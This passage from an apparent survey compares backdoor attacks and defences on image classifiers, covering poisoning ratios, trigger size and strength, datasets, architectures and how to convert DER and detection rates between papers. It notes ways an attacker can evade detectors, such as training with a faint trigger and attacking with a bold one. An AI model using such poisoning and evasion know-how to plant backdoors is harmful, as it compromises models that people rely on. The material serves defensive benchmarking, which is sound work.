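| I-BAU | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| NAD | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
| PDB | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 |

ASR climbs steeply with the poisoning ratio under the first four defences, but part of the climb must come from the attacks themselves. Abad and colleagues don't break down their undefended results by ratio, but BadExpert can serve as a rough baseline because it often leaves ASR almost unchanged. ASR under Spectral Signatures is 25 points lower than under BadExpert at a ratio of 0.5% but only 3 points lower at 20%, so Spectral Signatures probably helps a little when few images are poisoned. Metasift's low ASR at 0.5% is weak evidence that it works, because its clean accuracy never exceeds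 12.6%, even on models that were not attacked.

The average ASR after NAD falls from 33.2% to 20.5% as the poisoning ratio rises from 1% to 5%, but the average at 5% leaves out Narcissus, which can't exceed a ratio of 1% on CIFAR-100. If all attacks count equally, an ASR of 84% for Narcissus at 1% would explain the entire fall. Without a defence, Narcissus's ASR averaged between 47% and 84%, depending on the architecture. The results therefore show that NAD doesn't get much worse as the ratio rises, but not that it gets better.

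In both studies, Spectral Signatures does worse as the poisoning ratio rises, and I-BAU is fairly insensitive to it. NAD does not steadily deteriorate in either study, although in BackdoorBench its ASR usually rises until the ratio reaches 5%, then falls. Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the ratio rises, while Wu and colleagues stress that attacks with a high ratio may be easier to stop. Each conclusion fits some defences but not all.

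### Stronger triggers

For BadNets, the simplest measure of trigger strength is patch size. Wu and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, apparently at a poisoning ratio of 10%, since the 3×3 result matches the one above. The last row shows ASR after ANP with the mildest of five pruning thresholds. All figures are percentages.

| | 1×1 | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
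| ASR, no defence | 64.61 | 90.23 | 95.03 | 96.94 | 97.87 |
| C-Acc, no defence | 88.81 | 90.20 | 91.32 | 92.12 | 93.24 |
| ASR after ANP | 38.08 | 17.92 | 8.09 | 4.97 | 6.29 |

A larger patch makes the attack more successful and, up to 4×4, makes the backdoor easier to remove. A single white pixel works on only 65% of images, but the backdoor is much more likely to survive ANP. Clean accuracy also rises with patch size, probably because the network can't always detect a one-pixel patch, particularly after random alterations to the training images. When it can't, a frog labelled as an aeroplane has the same effect on training as any other wrong label.

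A small patch also makes ABL more sensitive to its settings. With the suite's usual setting, which keeps the early training loss near 0.5, ABL stopped patches of every size. With the one-pixel patch, raising that level to 1.3 made the network give every image the target label. The same change did no harm with the 5×5 patch.

For other triggers, "strength" is harder to reduce to one number. Wu and colleagues found that the Blended attack's ASR depended heavily on its blending weight, and that the network learned poisoned images faster at higher weights. For WaNet, the number of control points in the warping grid mattered most, and ASR stayed low until that number reached a certain level, whatever the attack's other setting. For LC, ASR fell sharply once the trigger's visibility dropped below a fifth of its full level.

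The shape of a pattern can matter as much as its size. In the 2022 tests, SIG's ASR rose from 48.31% to 97.18% as the frequency of its wave pattern increased from 1 to 5. A higher frequency makes the stripes narrower but not brighter.

Input-aware showed no clear relationship between mask size and ASR. Tripling the share of the image covered by the mask raised ASR on CIFAR-10 from 89.22% to 95.58%, but on GTSRB the smallest and largest masks gave almost identical values, with a dip to 88.88% between them. The suite's main CIFAR-10 results list 98.26% for the smallest of these masks at a poisoning ratio of 10%. If both tests used the same ratio, two runs with the same settings differed by more than the gain from tripling the mask.

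### When the attacker changes the trigger after training

Benchmarks normally use the same trigger in training and testing, but an attacker doesn't have to. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the Blended cartoon at weights of 10%, 20% and 30%, then tested each network at all three. The network trained on the faintest cartoon also responded to the stronger ones, but the one trained on the strongest did not respond easily to fainter ones. Wu and colleagues call this effect trigger generalization.

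The 2024 edition extended the test to weights from 0.01 to 0.4, different strengths of SIG, and BadNets patches in five positions. Wu and colleagues found that a backdoor generally responded to a wider range of triggers at higher poisoning ratios. Stronger test triggers again tended to work better, if the training trigger was strong enough for the network to learn.

On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with a BadNets patch in one top corner also responded to a patch in the other top corner, but not to one in a bottom corner. Random horizontal mirroring of the training images, a common form of data augmentation, would produce this pattern because it moves patches between left and right but never between top and bottom. The pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, so this explanation works only if the suite applies mirroring differently to the two datasets.

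Wu and colleagues also measured the share of the network's neurons that each test trigger activated. This share fell as the patch moved further from its training position and rose with the blending weight, in line with the changes in ASR.

These results matter for comparing detectors that work at different stages. An attacker can poison the training set with a faint cartoon and later attack the model with a bold one, so a detector that checks the training set faces the weak trigger, while one that checks incoming images faces the strong one. A benchmark that uses one blending weight throughout can't show how well either detector would do against this attack. It may also underestimate the attack, because ASR can be low at the training weight but higher when the attacker makes the cartoon more visible.

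### Strengthening a backdoor in order to find it

A detector can fail because the temporary model has barely learned the trigger. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) proposes training that model with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the technique behind FT-SAM, to try to make it learn the trigger better. SAM lowers the loss and its sharpness together.

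Training this way on the suspect dataset is meant to widen the difference between poisoned and clean images so that an existing detector can tell them apart more easily. Strengthening the backdoor does no harm because the defender can discard this temporary model and train the final one on the filtered data.

FT-SAM instead uses SAM to remove a backdoor. It trains a finished model on clean images only, which shrinks the weights of the neurons involved in the backdoor. The temporary model trains on both clean and poisoned images, so SAM can strengthen the link between the trigger and the target label. A defender who confused the two and kept the temporary model could end up with a stronger backdoor than ordinary training would produce.

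## How dataset and architecture change the results

Most of the scores so far come from CIFAR-10 and a small ResNet, as is typical in the field. In their survey, Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. Changing the dataset or the network can reverse the ranking of two defences or determine whether a trigger works.

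### The number of classes

In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets when they used PreAct-ResNet18 with a 5% poisoning ratio. On Tiny ImageNet, a defence can score about 0.71 just by ruining the model, so a lower score against a strong attack means that the trigger still works on some images.

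How well defences restore the correct label also varies by dataset. Wu and colleagues measured how far ASR and R-Acc together fell short of 100%. This gap increased with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They reason that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more classes.

Clean accuracy probably explains much of this ordering. Perfect removal makes the model as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones, so the gap should roughly equal the model's error rate on clean images. The table gives that error rate for PreAct-ResNet18, along with the number of poisoned and clean images in the target class at a 5% poisoning ratio, assuming classes of equal size.

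| Dataset | Classes | Error rate on clean images | Poisoned images in target class | Clean images in target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.35% | 2,500 | 4,750 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 1.89% | 1,960 | about 870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29.03% | 2,500 | 475 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 42.19% | 5,000 | 475 |

In the 2022 edition, Wu and colleagues found almost no gap in most results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but a clear gap in most results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The datasets split the same way by error rate. Error rates don't explain why the gap is larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 results, so the number of classes may have a separate effect.

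More classes also mean fewer images per class, so at the same poisoning ratio, poisoned images are a minority of the target class on CIFAR-10 but outnumber the clean ones by more than ten to one on Tiny ImageNet. A defender with 5% of the training data has 250 clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and only 25 on Tiny ImageNet. That shortage can't fully explain the low DER, since the defender also has only 25 per class on CIFAR-100. In the suite's 2022 settings, networks also trained for longer on Tiny ImageNet, for 200 epochs compared with 50 or 100 on the other datasets.

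Some defences do no worse on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues report in their 2022 supplement that ABL was very effective there against all eight attacks, whereas ANP did best on CIFAR-10. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures changed little from one dataset to another.

Without a defense, Blended was the most stable attack across datasets and BadNets the least. The BadNets trigger worked less often on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of those datasets. Its success rate rose again on Tiny ImageNet, but the suite uses a larger patch there, so comparing BadNets across the four datasets mixes the effects of the images and the patch size. The patch-size tests also include an exception to the complexity explanation, since a single white pixel worked on 92.25% of GTSRB images but only 64.61% of CIFAR-10 images.

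### From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet

Wu and colleagues also planted two backdoors in PreAct-ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used a poisoning ratio of 0.1% because each of the 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1% of the data, and at a higher ratio the poisoned images would outnumber the target class's original images. BadNets reached an ASR of 75.86% and Blended reached 98.59%. At the same ratio on CIFAR-10, BadNets reached only 1.23%. A ratio of 0.1% is 50 images on CIFAR-10 and more than 1,000 on ImageNet, so the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share.

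Some attacks fail on ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues measured an average attack success rate (ASR) of 96% to 100% for AdvDoor on CIFAR-100, depending on the network, but less than 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. Narcissus also stayed below 2% on ImageNet-1K, probably because a clean-label attacker can alter at most 0.1% of the data. On the same dataset, BadNets averaged about 80%, Blended 85% to 91% and WaNet 48% to 68%.

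The table compares several defences on the two datasets at a poisoning ratio of 5%. It gives clean accuracy / ASR in per cent, averaged over attacks and architectures.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.2 / 47.5 | 71.1 / 0.5 |
| NAD | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| I-BAU | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3 / 17.9 | 14.4 / 11.0 |
| SCALE-UP | 61.2 / 78.0 | 19.0 / 87.1 |
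| BadExpert | 82.2 / 87.9 | 76.9 / 69.0 |

Metasift is nearly useless on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it is the only defence that combines high clean accuracy with an ASR near zero. It kept the ASR of BadNets, Blended and WaNet at or below 0.7% there. All three attacks work well without a defence, so weak attacks do not explain the low ASR. Dataset size may explain why the results differ. If Metasift keeps only a small share of the images as clean, that share contains many images of each class in ImageNet, but may be too small to train on in CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class.

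NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 but reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to 0.1%, the accuracy of a model that gives every image the same label. Its ASR there is meaningless, because it is 100% if that label is the target class and zero otherwise. NAD's average ASR was exactly 50.0% at four of the five poisoning ratios, including the ratio of zero, where there was no backdoor to remove, apparently because half of the models gave every image the target label.

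SCALE-UP's results on unattacked models suggest that the false alarm rate also depends on the dataset. Without a defence, these models had an average clean accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. With SCALE-UP, their accuracy fell to 62.4% and 20.2%. If a flagged image counts as an error, SCALE-UP flagged about a fifth of the clean images that the CIFAR-100 models classify correctly, and about 70% of those that the ImageNet-1K models classify correctly.

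Some defences have no ImageNet results. AIBD, PDB and incompatibility clustering did not finish within ten hours, and some runs failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. PDB was one of the two best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

Abad and colleagues propose the mean absolute difference score (MADS) to measure how consistent a defence is across datasets. For each experiment, they take the defence's ASR on every dataset, calculate how far each value lies from the mean, and average these distances. They then average the results over all experiments. A defence that leaves ASRs of 0%, 5% and 10% on three datasets scores 3.3. Lower scores are better. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB came closest to zero, but the first two lose most or nearly all of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB fails there. MADS ignores clean accuracy, so a defence that destroys the model on every dataset can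 still score well.

### Which networks learn which triggers

The next table shows how the attack success rate (ASR) of undefended attacks on CIFAR-10 changes as the poisoning ratio rises from 5% to 10%, using Wu and colleagues' 2022 results. ASR is in per cent, and the second column gives the accuracy of a clean network.

| Network | Clean | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | SSBA | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
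| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.90 | 88.74 → 95.03 | 99.61 → 99.92 | 85.50 → 89.73 | 94.91 → 97.86 | 90.20 → 98.26 |
| VGG-19 | 91.38 | 94.36 → 95.93 | 97.98 → 99.12 | 3.96 → 88.90 | 81.19 → 91.86 | 71.66 → 94.59 |
| DenseNet-161 | 86.82 | 79.87 → 89.68 | 96.62 → 98.79 | 36.49 → 73.81 | 60.30 → 84.13 | 79.39 → 94.41 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84.44 | 90.00 → 93.39 | 97.33 → 98.76 | 2.89 → 70.88 | 69.64 → 85.06 | 81.37 → 89.17 |
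| EfficientNet-B3 | 64.69 | 5.89 → 9.51 | 74.83 → 87.76 | 6.54 → 7.93 | 9.90 → 24.40 | 76.47 → 94.96 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, EfficientNet-B3 did not learn the BadNets, WaNet or SSBA backdoors. It did learn the Blended cartoon and the conspicuous Input-aware pattern, and the wave pattern of SIG worked on 99.14% of images. Wu and colleagues trained every network from scratch without the usual refinements, and EfficientNet-B3 learned CIFAR-10 badly, misclassifying a third of ordinary images. That weakness may also explain why it missed triggers such as the nine-pixel BadNets patch, so the three failures are not evidence that it resists backdoors.

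For WaNet, the architecture seems to determine how many poisoned images the attack needs. PreAct-ResNet18 learned the warp at a 5% poisoning rate, while VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large learned it at 10% but not at 5%. At 5%, a low ASR on VGG-19 after a defence is therefore no evidence that the defence stops WaNet. Some defences raised the ASR, from 3.96% to 36.68% for Activation Clustering, 61.62% for ABL and 70.89% for Spectral Signatures.

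### The backdoor activation ratio

The 2024 edition compares PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny. Blended had a similar ASR in all three networks, and BadNets was particularly strong in VGG19-BN. But SSBA, WaNet and the colour-coarsening attack BppAttack generally had a lower ASR in VGG19-BN than in the other two.

To investigate, Wu and colleagues defined the backdoor activation ratio (BAR), which they calculate for each layer of a network:

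1. Pass a set of images through the network, half of them clean and half with the trigger.
2. For each neuron, find the k images that activate it most strongly.
3. Calculate the share of those k images that carry the trigger.
4. Take the highest share among the layer's neurons as the layer's BAR.

With k = 10, a layer's BAR is at least 0.9 if nine of the ten images that most activate one of its neurons carry the trigger. Half of all the images carry the trigger, so they should make up about half of the top ten for a neuron that does not respond to it. A BAR near 0.5 therefore does not indicate a backdoor, even though the scale starts at zero.

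Wu and colleagues plotted BAR from the first layer to the last at a poisoning ratio of 1%. For each attack, the networks with a larger area under this curve also had a higher ASR. The curves for VGG19-BN varied widely and sometimes stayed low even in the top layers, while those for the other two networks were much more stable.

VGG19-BN is the only one of the three without residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that a signal can bypass the block. Wu and colleagues suggest that these connections may amplify the backdoor's signal, but they call this a preliminary observation, and the 2022 results give reason to doubt it. MobileNetV3-Large and EfficientNet-B3 also have residual connections, yet WaNet failed in both at 5%, as it did in VGG-19, and SSBA had a lower ASR in MobileNetV3-Large than in VGG-19.

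The match between BAR and ASR is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a network hasn't learned a trigger, its neurons are unlikely to respond to it, so both scores will be low whatever the cause. BAR is mainly useful for showing which layers respond to the trigger.

### Removal on other convolutional networks

On PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning ratio of 10%, ANP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 3% for all five triggers. ABL did the same for every trigger except Input-aware, while fine-tuning left Blended at 96%. The table gives ASR in per cent after the same defences on three other networks, also from the 2022 CIFAR-10 results.

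| Network | Defence | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | SSBA | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Fine-tuning | 25.42 | 94.37 | 30.04 | 46.28 | 13.39 |
| VGG-19 | ABL | 93.92 | 99.48 | 91.77 | 8.69 | 86.48 |
| DenseNet-161 | Fine-tuning | 32.70 | 81.83 | 2.34 | 32.84 | 2.69 |
| DenseNet-161 | ANP | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 4.06 |
| DenseNet-161 | ABL | 1.02 | 2.16 | 97.74 | 0.59 | 13.14 |
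| MobileNetV3-Large | Fine-tuning | 3.00 | 12.27 | 4.14 | 6.94 | 7.09 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | ANP | 3.72 | 95.02 | 4.71 | 58.59 | 89.17 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | ABL | 83.59 | 79.02 | 58.71 | 31.27 | 78.38 |

ANP and fine-tuning swap ranks on MobileNetV3-Large, where fine-tuning, the simplest defence, nearly removed the Blended backdoor and ANP barely affected it. Fine-tuning also brought Blended down to 8.60% on EfficientNet-B3. These two networks had the lowest clean accuracy, which is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning works best on networks that don't yet fit the clean images well. DenseNet-161 is less consistent with this idea. Its clean accuracy was only about two points above MobileNetV3-Large's, but fine-tuning left Blended at 81.83%. However, accuracy on test images is only a rough guide to how well a network fits its training images.

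ABL's performance also depends on the architecture. The setting that stopped BadNets patches of every size on PreAct-ResNet18 did not stop patches from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels on VGG-19, where their ASR was 89% to 97%.

ANP needs batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values in each channel, as do the pruning methods EP and BNP. ANP therefore has no results on the VGG-19 used in the 2022 edition, which lacks these layers. The 2024 edition switched to VGG19-BN, which has them, but also added ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, whose standard versions use a different kind of normalisation. Even if ANP scores well on ResNets, it may need redesigning before it can be applied to a transformer.

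Batch normalisation also affects DBD, which was unstable on the plain VGG-19 but stable on a version with batch normalisation layers. On the plain version, DBD's clean accuracy was 10.00% for all eight attacks at a poisoning ratio of 10%, so each model gave every image the same label. For three of the attacks, that label was not the target, so the reported ASR was a perfect 0.00%.

### Vision transformers

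For the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pre-trained ViT-B/16 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with a poisoning ratio of 10%. For the data-poisoning attacks, they added the trigger to the 32×32 image and then enlarged it to 224×224. The enlargement made the white BadNets patch 21 pixels wide, larger than one of the network's 16-pixel tiles. They did not include WaNet. The table gives clean accuracy / ASR in per cent.

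| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.58 / 94.11 | 42.00 / 8.81 | 36.09 / 11.12 | 10.00 / 0.00 |
| Blended | 96.47 / 99.72 | 41.36 / 7.24 | 44.92 / 3.90 | 96.88 / 99.81 |
| SSBA | 96.30 / 97.58 | 45.35 / 7.62 | 46.24 / 8.17 | 96.78 / 98.22 |
| Input-aware | 92.10 / 96.28 | 89.56 / 25.14 | 43.13 / 7.79 | 96.70 / 93.21 |
| SIG | 87.01 / 92.60 | 44.46 / 0.78 | 87.01 / 92.60 | 87.60 / 86.47 |
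| LC | 86.87 / 99.84 | 33.03 / 16.40 | 40.68 / 11.17 | 87.33 / 99.76 |

All six triggers work on the transformer. Fine-tuning reduces Blended's ASR from 99.72% to 7.24%, but it also reduces clean accuracy from 96.47% to 41.36%, so the DER is only 0.69. ABL either leaves the backdoor in place or, for BadNets, produces a model that gives every image the same label. Neural Cleanse also fine-tunes the model and reduces clean accuracy about as much as fine-tuning alone, except on the SIG model, which it evidently didn't flag as backdoored.

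Wu and colleagues conclude that defences proven on convolutional networks may not suit transformers, but their learning rate could also explain the results. They used the same settings for the transformer as for the other networks, and a learning rate suited to a small ResNet could erase much of what a large pre-trained transformer has learned. The Input-aware model kept 89.56% clean accuracy after fine-tuning, so the collapse isn't inevitable. Without a run at a lower learning rate, these results are weak evidence that fine-tuning can't repair a transformer.

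Abad and colleagues also found that many defences did worst on ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100. Trap and Replace reduced the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the transformer; clean accuracy on DenseNet-121 was about 63%. On MNIST, many defences that preserved the clean accuracy of convolutional networks lowered the transformer's considerably. On ImageNet-1K, however, the transformer with Metasift was the most usable combination, with high clean accuracy and an ASR near zero.

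The transformer's poor results on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to stronger attacks. Without a defence, Blended had an average ASR of 99.46% on ViT-B/16, about twice its rate on the convolutional networks. It also left the transformer's clean accuracy at 91%, while VGG-19's fell from 72.44% to 54.42%. But WaNet's ASR was about the same on the transformer as on ResNet-18, and Narcissus's was lower on the transformer than on any convolutional network. A ranking of architectures by ASR after a defence therefore depends on which triggers the average includes.

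Architecture made less difference to whole-model detection. Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and BAN on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and Unicorn on CIFAR-100 only. On average, the detectors did only slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. The weight test of Karayalçin and colleagues was built for transformers, but its performance can still depend heavily on the trigger.

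## How far published numbers can be compared

The same attack can differ greatly in strength between papers, even when the dataset and poisoning ratio are the same. At a ratio of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, BadNets reached an ASR of 1.23% in the 2022 BackdoorBench results of Wu and colleagues and 99.92% in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, although both teams used a 3×3 patch and 50 poisoned images. An ASR of 1% after a defence would mean that the defence had removed the backdoor in Yang and colleagues' version, but it would not show that the defence worked against the BackdoorBench version, which had already failed.

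### Different triggers under one name

BackdoorBench puts a white square in the lower right corner of the image. Yang and colleagues use a random patch at a random position and keep both fixed for every image in an attack. White areas are common in photographs, so a random pattern is probably a clearer signal for the network. Random data augmentation during training may also damage a patch that touches the edge. But the teams also used different networks and optimisers, so the patches may explain only part of the gap.

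The table compares undefended ASR on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for attacks that both teams ran at the same ratio.

| Attack | Poisoning ratio | BackdoorBench, 2022 | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1% | 1.23 | 99.92 |
| Blended | 5% | 99.61 | 96.86 |
| WaNet | 5% | 85.50 | 84.46 |
| Input-aware | 5% | 90.20 | 91.68 |
| LC | 5% | 99.50 | 88.52 |

The two teams' figures for WaNet agree to within two points, as do their figures for Input-aware. Both teams trained PreAct-ResNet18 for these attacks and generally took an attack's settings from its original paper where they could. BadNets and Blended are older and less precisely specified, so people fill in the details differently.

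The two Blended results are also similar, but they come from different triggers. BackdoorBench mixes a cartoon into the whole image at a weight of 0.2. Yang and colleagues use the same weight for a random 3×3 patch, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels. The cartoon reached an ASR of 93.30% at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, so the patch needed roughly ten times as many poisoned images to work about as well. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also call a small faint patch Blended.

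Neural Cleanse found the target class of the Blended attack in 82% of Yang and colleagues' runs, but it had no effect on the Blended backdoor in the 2022 BackdoorBench results. These findings are compatible because Neural Cleanse searches for a small mask, and only Yang and colleagues' trigger is small.

Papers that name the same dataset may also use different portions of it. Yang and colleagues use the first 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet (20,000 images), while BackdoorBench uses all 200 classes (100,000 images). A poisoning ratio of 1% therefore means 200 poisoned images in the smaller version and 1,000 in the full one. Each class has 500 images, so the poisoned images are a minority of the target class in the smaller version and a majority in the full one. That difference alone could reverse the result of a detector that treats the smaller group as poisoned.

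Mistakes in code can also change an attack. *BackFed* (2025) is a benchmark suite for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. It reports that most attacks in that field added the trigger after normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values before they enter the network. Correcting this made the attacks much weaker, possibly because a trigger added after normalisation can contain values that no image file could produce. Two implementations of the same published trigger can therefore give very different results, though this is not evidence that BackdoorBench contains the same mistake.

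### Choosing the poisoning ratio

There is no agreed standard for the poisoning ratio. BackdoorBench runs every attack at the same fixed ratios, while Yang and colleagues look for the lowest ratio that gives an ASR of about 90%. The models of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues have ratios from 5% to 50%. Abad and colleagues found that 5% of defence papers used a ratio of 0.5% and 10% used a ratio of 20%.

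Some attacks barely work when every trigger gets the same number of poisoned images. Using the lowest poisoning ratio at which each attack works makes their success rates similar, but the number of poisoned images then varies widely. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, WaNet had 2,500 poisoned images and BadNets had 50, so if a detector finds WaNet more easily, the extra images may be the reason. These ratios were not all the lowest possible, since BadNets worked on 99.92% of images and could probably have worked with fewer than 50 poisoned ones.

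At a poisoning ratio of 50%, the target class on CIFAR-10 would contain 25,000 poisoned images and 2,500 clean ones. An average over models with ratios from 5% to 50% can't be compared with a result at 1%, because it doesn't show how well the detector works near 5%, let alone below it.

Papers also count poisoned images differently. Yang and colleagues describe an attack that puts the trigger on both mislabelled and correctly labelled images, but the rate they list counts only the mislabelled ones. The "0.1%" version therefore puts the trigger on 0.2% of the training set.

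### Converting DER

A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. One that eliminates the attack without reducing clean accuracy has a DER of (1 + ASR) / 2, where ASR is the attack's success rate before the defence. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, SSBA has an ASR of 35.67% and Blended has 93.30%. Such a defence would therefore score 0.68 on SSBA and 0.97 on Blended.

If a defence scores 0.65 against both SSBA and Blended and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, it has lowered each attack success rate (ASR) by 30 percentage points. SSBA then works on 5.67% of images, so the defence has nearly removed it, but Blended still works on 63.30%.

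The table gives the highest possible DER for each trigger and ratio, calculated from the undefended ASRs in the 2022 CIFAR-10 results for PreAct-ResNet18.

| Trigger | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Blended | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| WaNet | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| SSBA | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
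| Input-aware | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Averaged over the five ratios, a flawless defence would score 25 points lower on WaNet than on Blended. The low mean only reflects attacks that never worked, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that warping triggers are hard to remove.

The remedy is to look up the ASR before the defence and calculate how much of the possible improvement the defence achieved. But Abad and colleagues found that many papers don't report the undefended ASR. Without it, readers can't interpret a DER or judge a low ASR.

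### Converting detection rates

TPR and FPR don't directly depend on how many items are poisoned, but precision does. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned:

precision = r × TPR / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)

where r is the share of poisoned items. Take a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. At a poisoning ratio of 10% on CIFAR-10, it flags 4,750 poisoned images and 2,250 clean ones, for a precision of 68%. At a ratio of 1%, it flags 475 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones, and precision is 16%. To get back to 68%, it would need an FPR of about 0.45%.

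F1 combines precision with TPR, so it also falls, from 79% to 28%, even though the detector is no worse at telling poisoned images from clean ones. An F1 score measured at a 10% poisoning ratio therefore can't be compared with one measured at 1% unless the reader can recover the TPR and FPR and recalculate F1 at a common ratio.

The same problem affects tests of whole models. One of the metanetworks that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested on Blended flagged every model and was right 9.2% of the time, so about 9% of the test models must have had a backdoor. Their simple method based on weight statistics had a recall of 77.5% and an F1 of 0.830 on BadNets. If the share of backdoored models was the same for BadNets, the method's precision was about 89% and its FPR was just under 1%.

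The share of models with backdoors may be very different on a public download site. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the same detector would have a precision of about 8%, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Other papers used an even higher share of backdoored models. Yang and colleagues tested ten clean models and ten backdoored ones per attack, and more than 90% of the models in HTell's main test had backdoors.

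### Default settings

BackdoorBench doesn't tune each method for each experiment. Wu and colleagues use the settings recommended in a method's original paper. If the paper recommends none, they search for settings that roughly reproduce its published results under the original conditions, then keep those settings for all other experiments.

They give two reasons. The first is that most methods have several settings with no rule for choosing them, and the best values may change with the dataset, the network and the attack, so a full search would take an enormous amount of computing. The second is that, even with unlimited computing, the best score from a search would be a poor guide to performance in practice, because a defender would still not know which values to use. They think sensitivity to settings should count as part of a method's performance.

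The second argument is a good one, as results for ABL show. While ABL looks for poisoned images, it tries to keep the training loss above a floor called the "flooding" value. Wu and colleagues varied this value against Input-aware triggers with masks of different densities. The table gives clean accuracy / ASR in per cent for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Mask density | No defence | 0.1 | 0.5 (default) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
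|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 (default) | 90.94 / 89.22 | 61.30 / 95.94 | 78.60 / 93.34 | 48.16 / 100.00 | 47.99 / 98.61 | 49.40 / 25.06 |
| 0.048 | 90.98 / 91.81 | 80.78 / 90.71 | 34.29 / 99.33 | 16.89 / 99.96 | 42.13 / 94.16 | 52.34 / 11.12 |
| 0.064 | 89.94 / 92.30 | 79.11 / 98.81 | 67.28 / 99.84 | 39.14 / 99.98 | 55.76 / 97.41 | 60.86 / 15.43 |
| 0.08 | 90.69 / 95.97 | 74.14 / 5.90 | 64.92 / 98.67 | 33.29 / 99.97 | 31.56 / 99.38 | 80.89 / 0.00 |
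| 0.096 | 90.61 / 95.58 | 87.96 / 0.27 | 34.55 / 99.83 | 10.19 / 100.00 | 15.27 / 99.88 | 82.02 / 0.00 |

Against Input-aware with the densest mask, ABL's DER is 0.96 at a flooding value of 0.1, 0.22 at the default and 0.10 at 0.9. One paper could honestly report that ABL stops the attack and another that it makes the model unusable. With the suite's default trigger, the conclusion depends less on the flooding value, since none of the five values gives a usable model.

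A real defender can't choose the value with the lowest ASR, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. Clean accuracy is easier to measure, but choosing the value with the highest clean accuracy would have removed the backdoor for only two of the five masks. A value that works on CIFAR-10 also may not work elsewhere. On GTSRB with the same network, no flooding value brought the ASR of Input-aware below 41%, and clean accuracy never rose above 65%.

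Default values still favour some methods. A setting that reproduces published results on CIFAR-10 may work poorly on Tiny ImageNet, so a low score there may come from the setting rather than the defence itself. Abad and colleagues also used default values throughout, which they say probably led them to underestimate several defences. They recommend that anyone who tunes a new defence put the same effort into tuning the defences it is compared with.

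The number of clean images available to the defender is another setting that varies. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, BTI-DBF had 250 clean images per class, PT-RED had 100, Neural Cleanse had 10 and plain MMBD had none. MMBD with CSO flagged 30% of clean models as backdoored when it had one clean image per class, and 4% when it had ten.

### One seed and many gaps

Wu and colleagues set the random seed to 0 for the whole 2022 grid. This makes the results reproducible but doesn't show whether they are typical. When they reran experiments with five seeds, most results varied little, except those of Neural Cleanse and of ABL at low ratios, so a single seed may be adequate for methods such as fine-tuning.

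An average over several runs can still mislead for a method like Neural Cleanse, which tends to work completely or not at all. If ASR is 1% in three runs and 99% in two, the mean is about 40%, which is far from the result of any single run. The number of runs in which the defence worked would be more useful. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting a mean with a measure of spread, which at least lets readers see that the results are unstable.

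The seed affects the attack as well as the defence. Attackers in these experiments usually poison randomly selected images, and Wu and colleagues note in the 2024 edition that ASR often fluctuates widely when they repeat an attack. Two defences tested on separately trained models may therefore have faced attacks of different strength.

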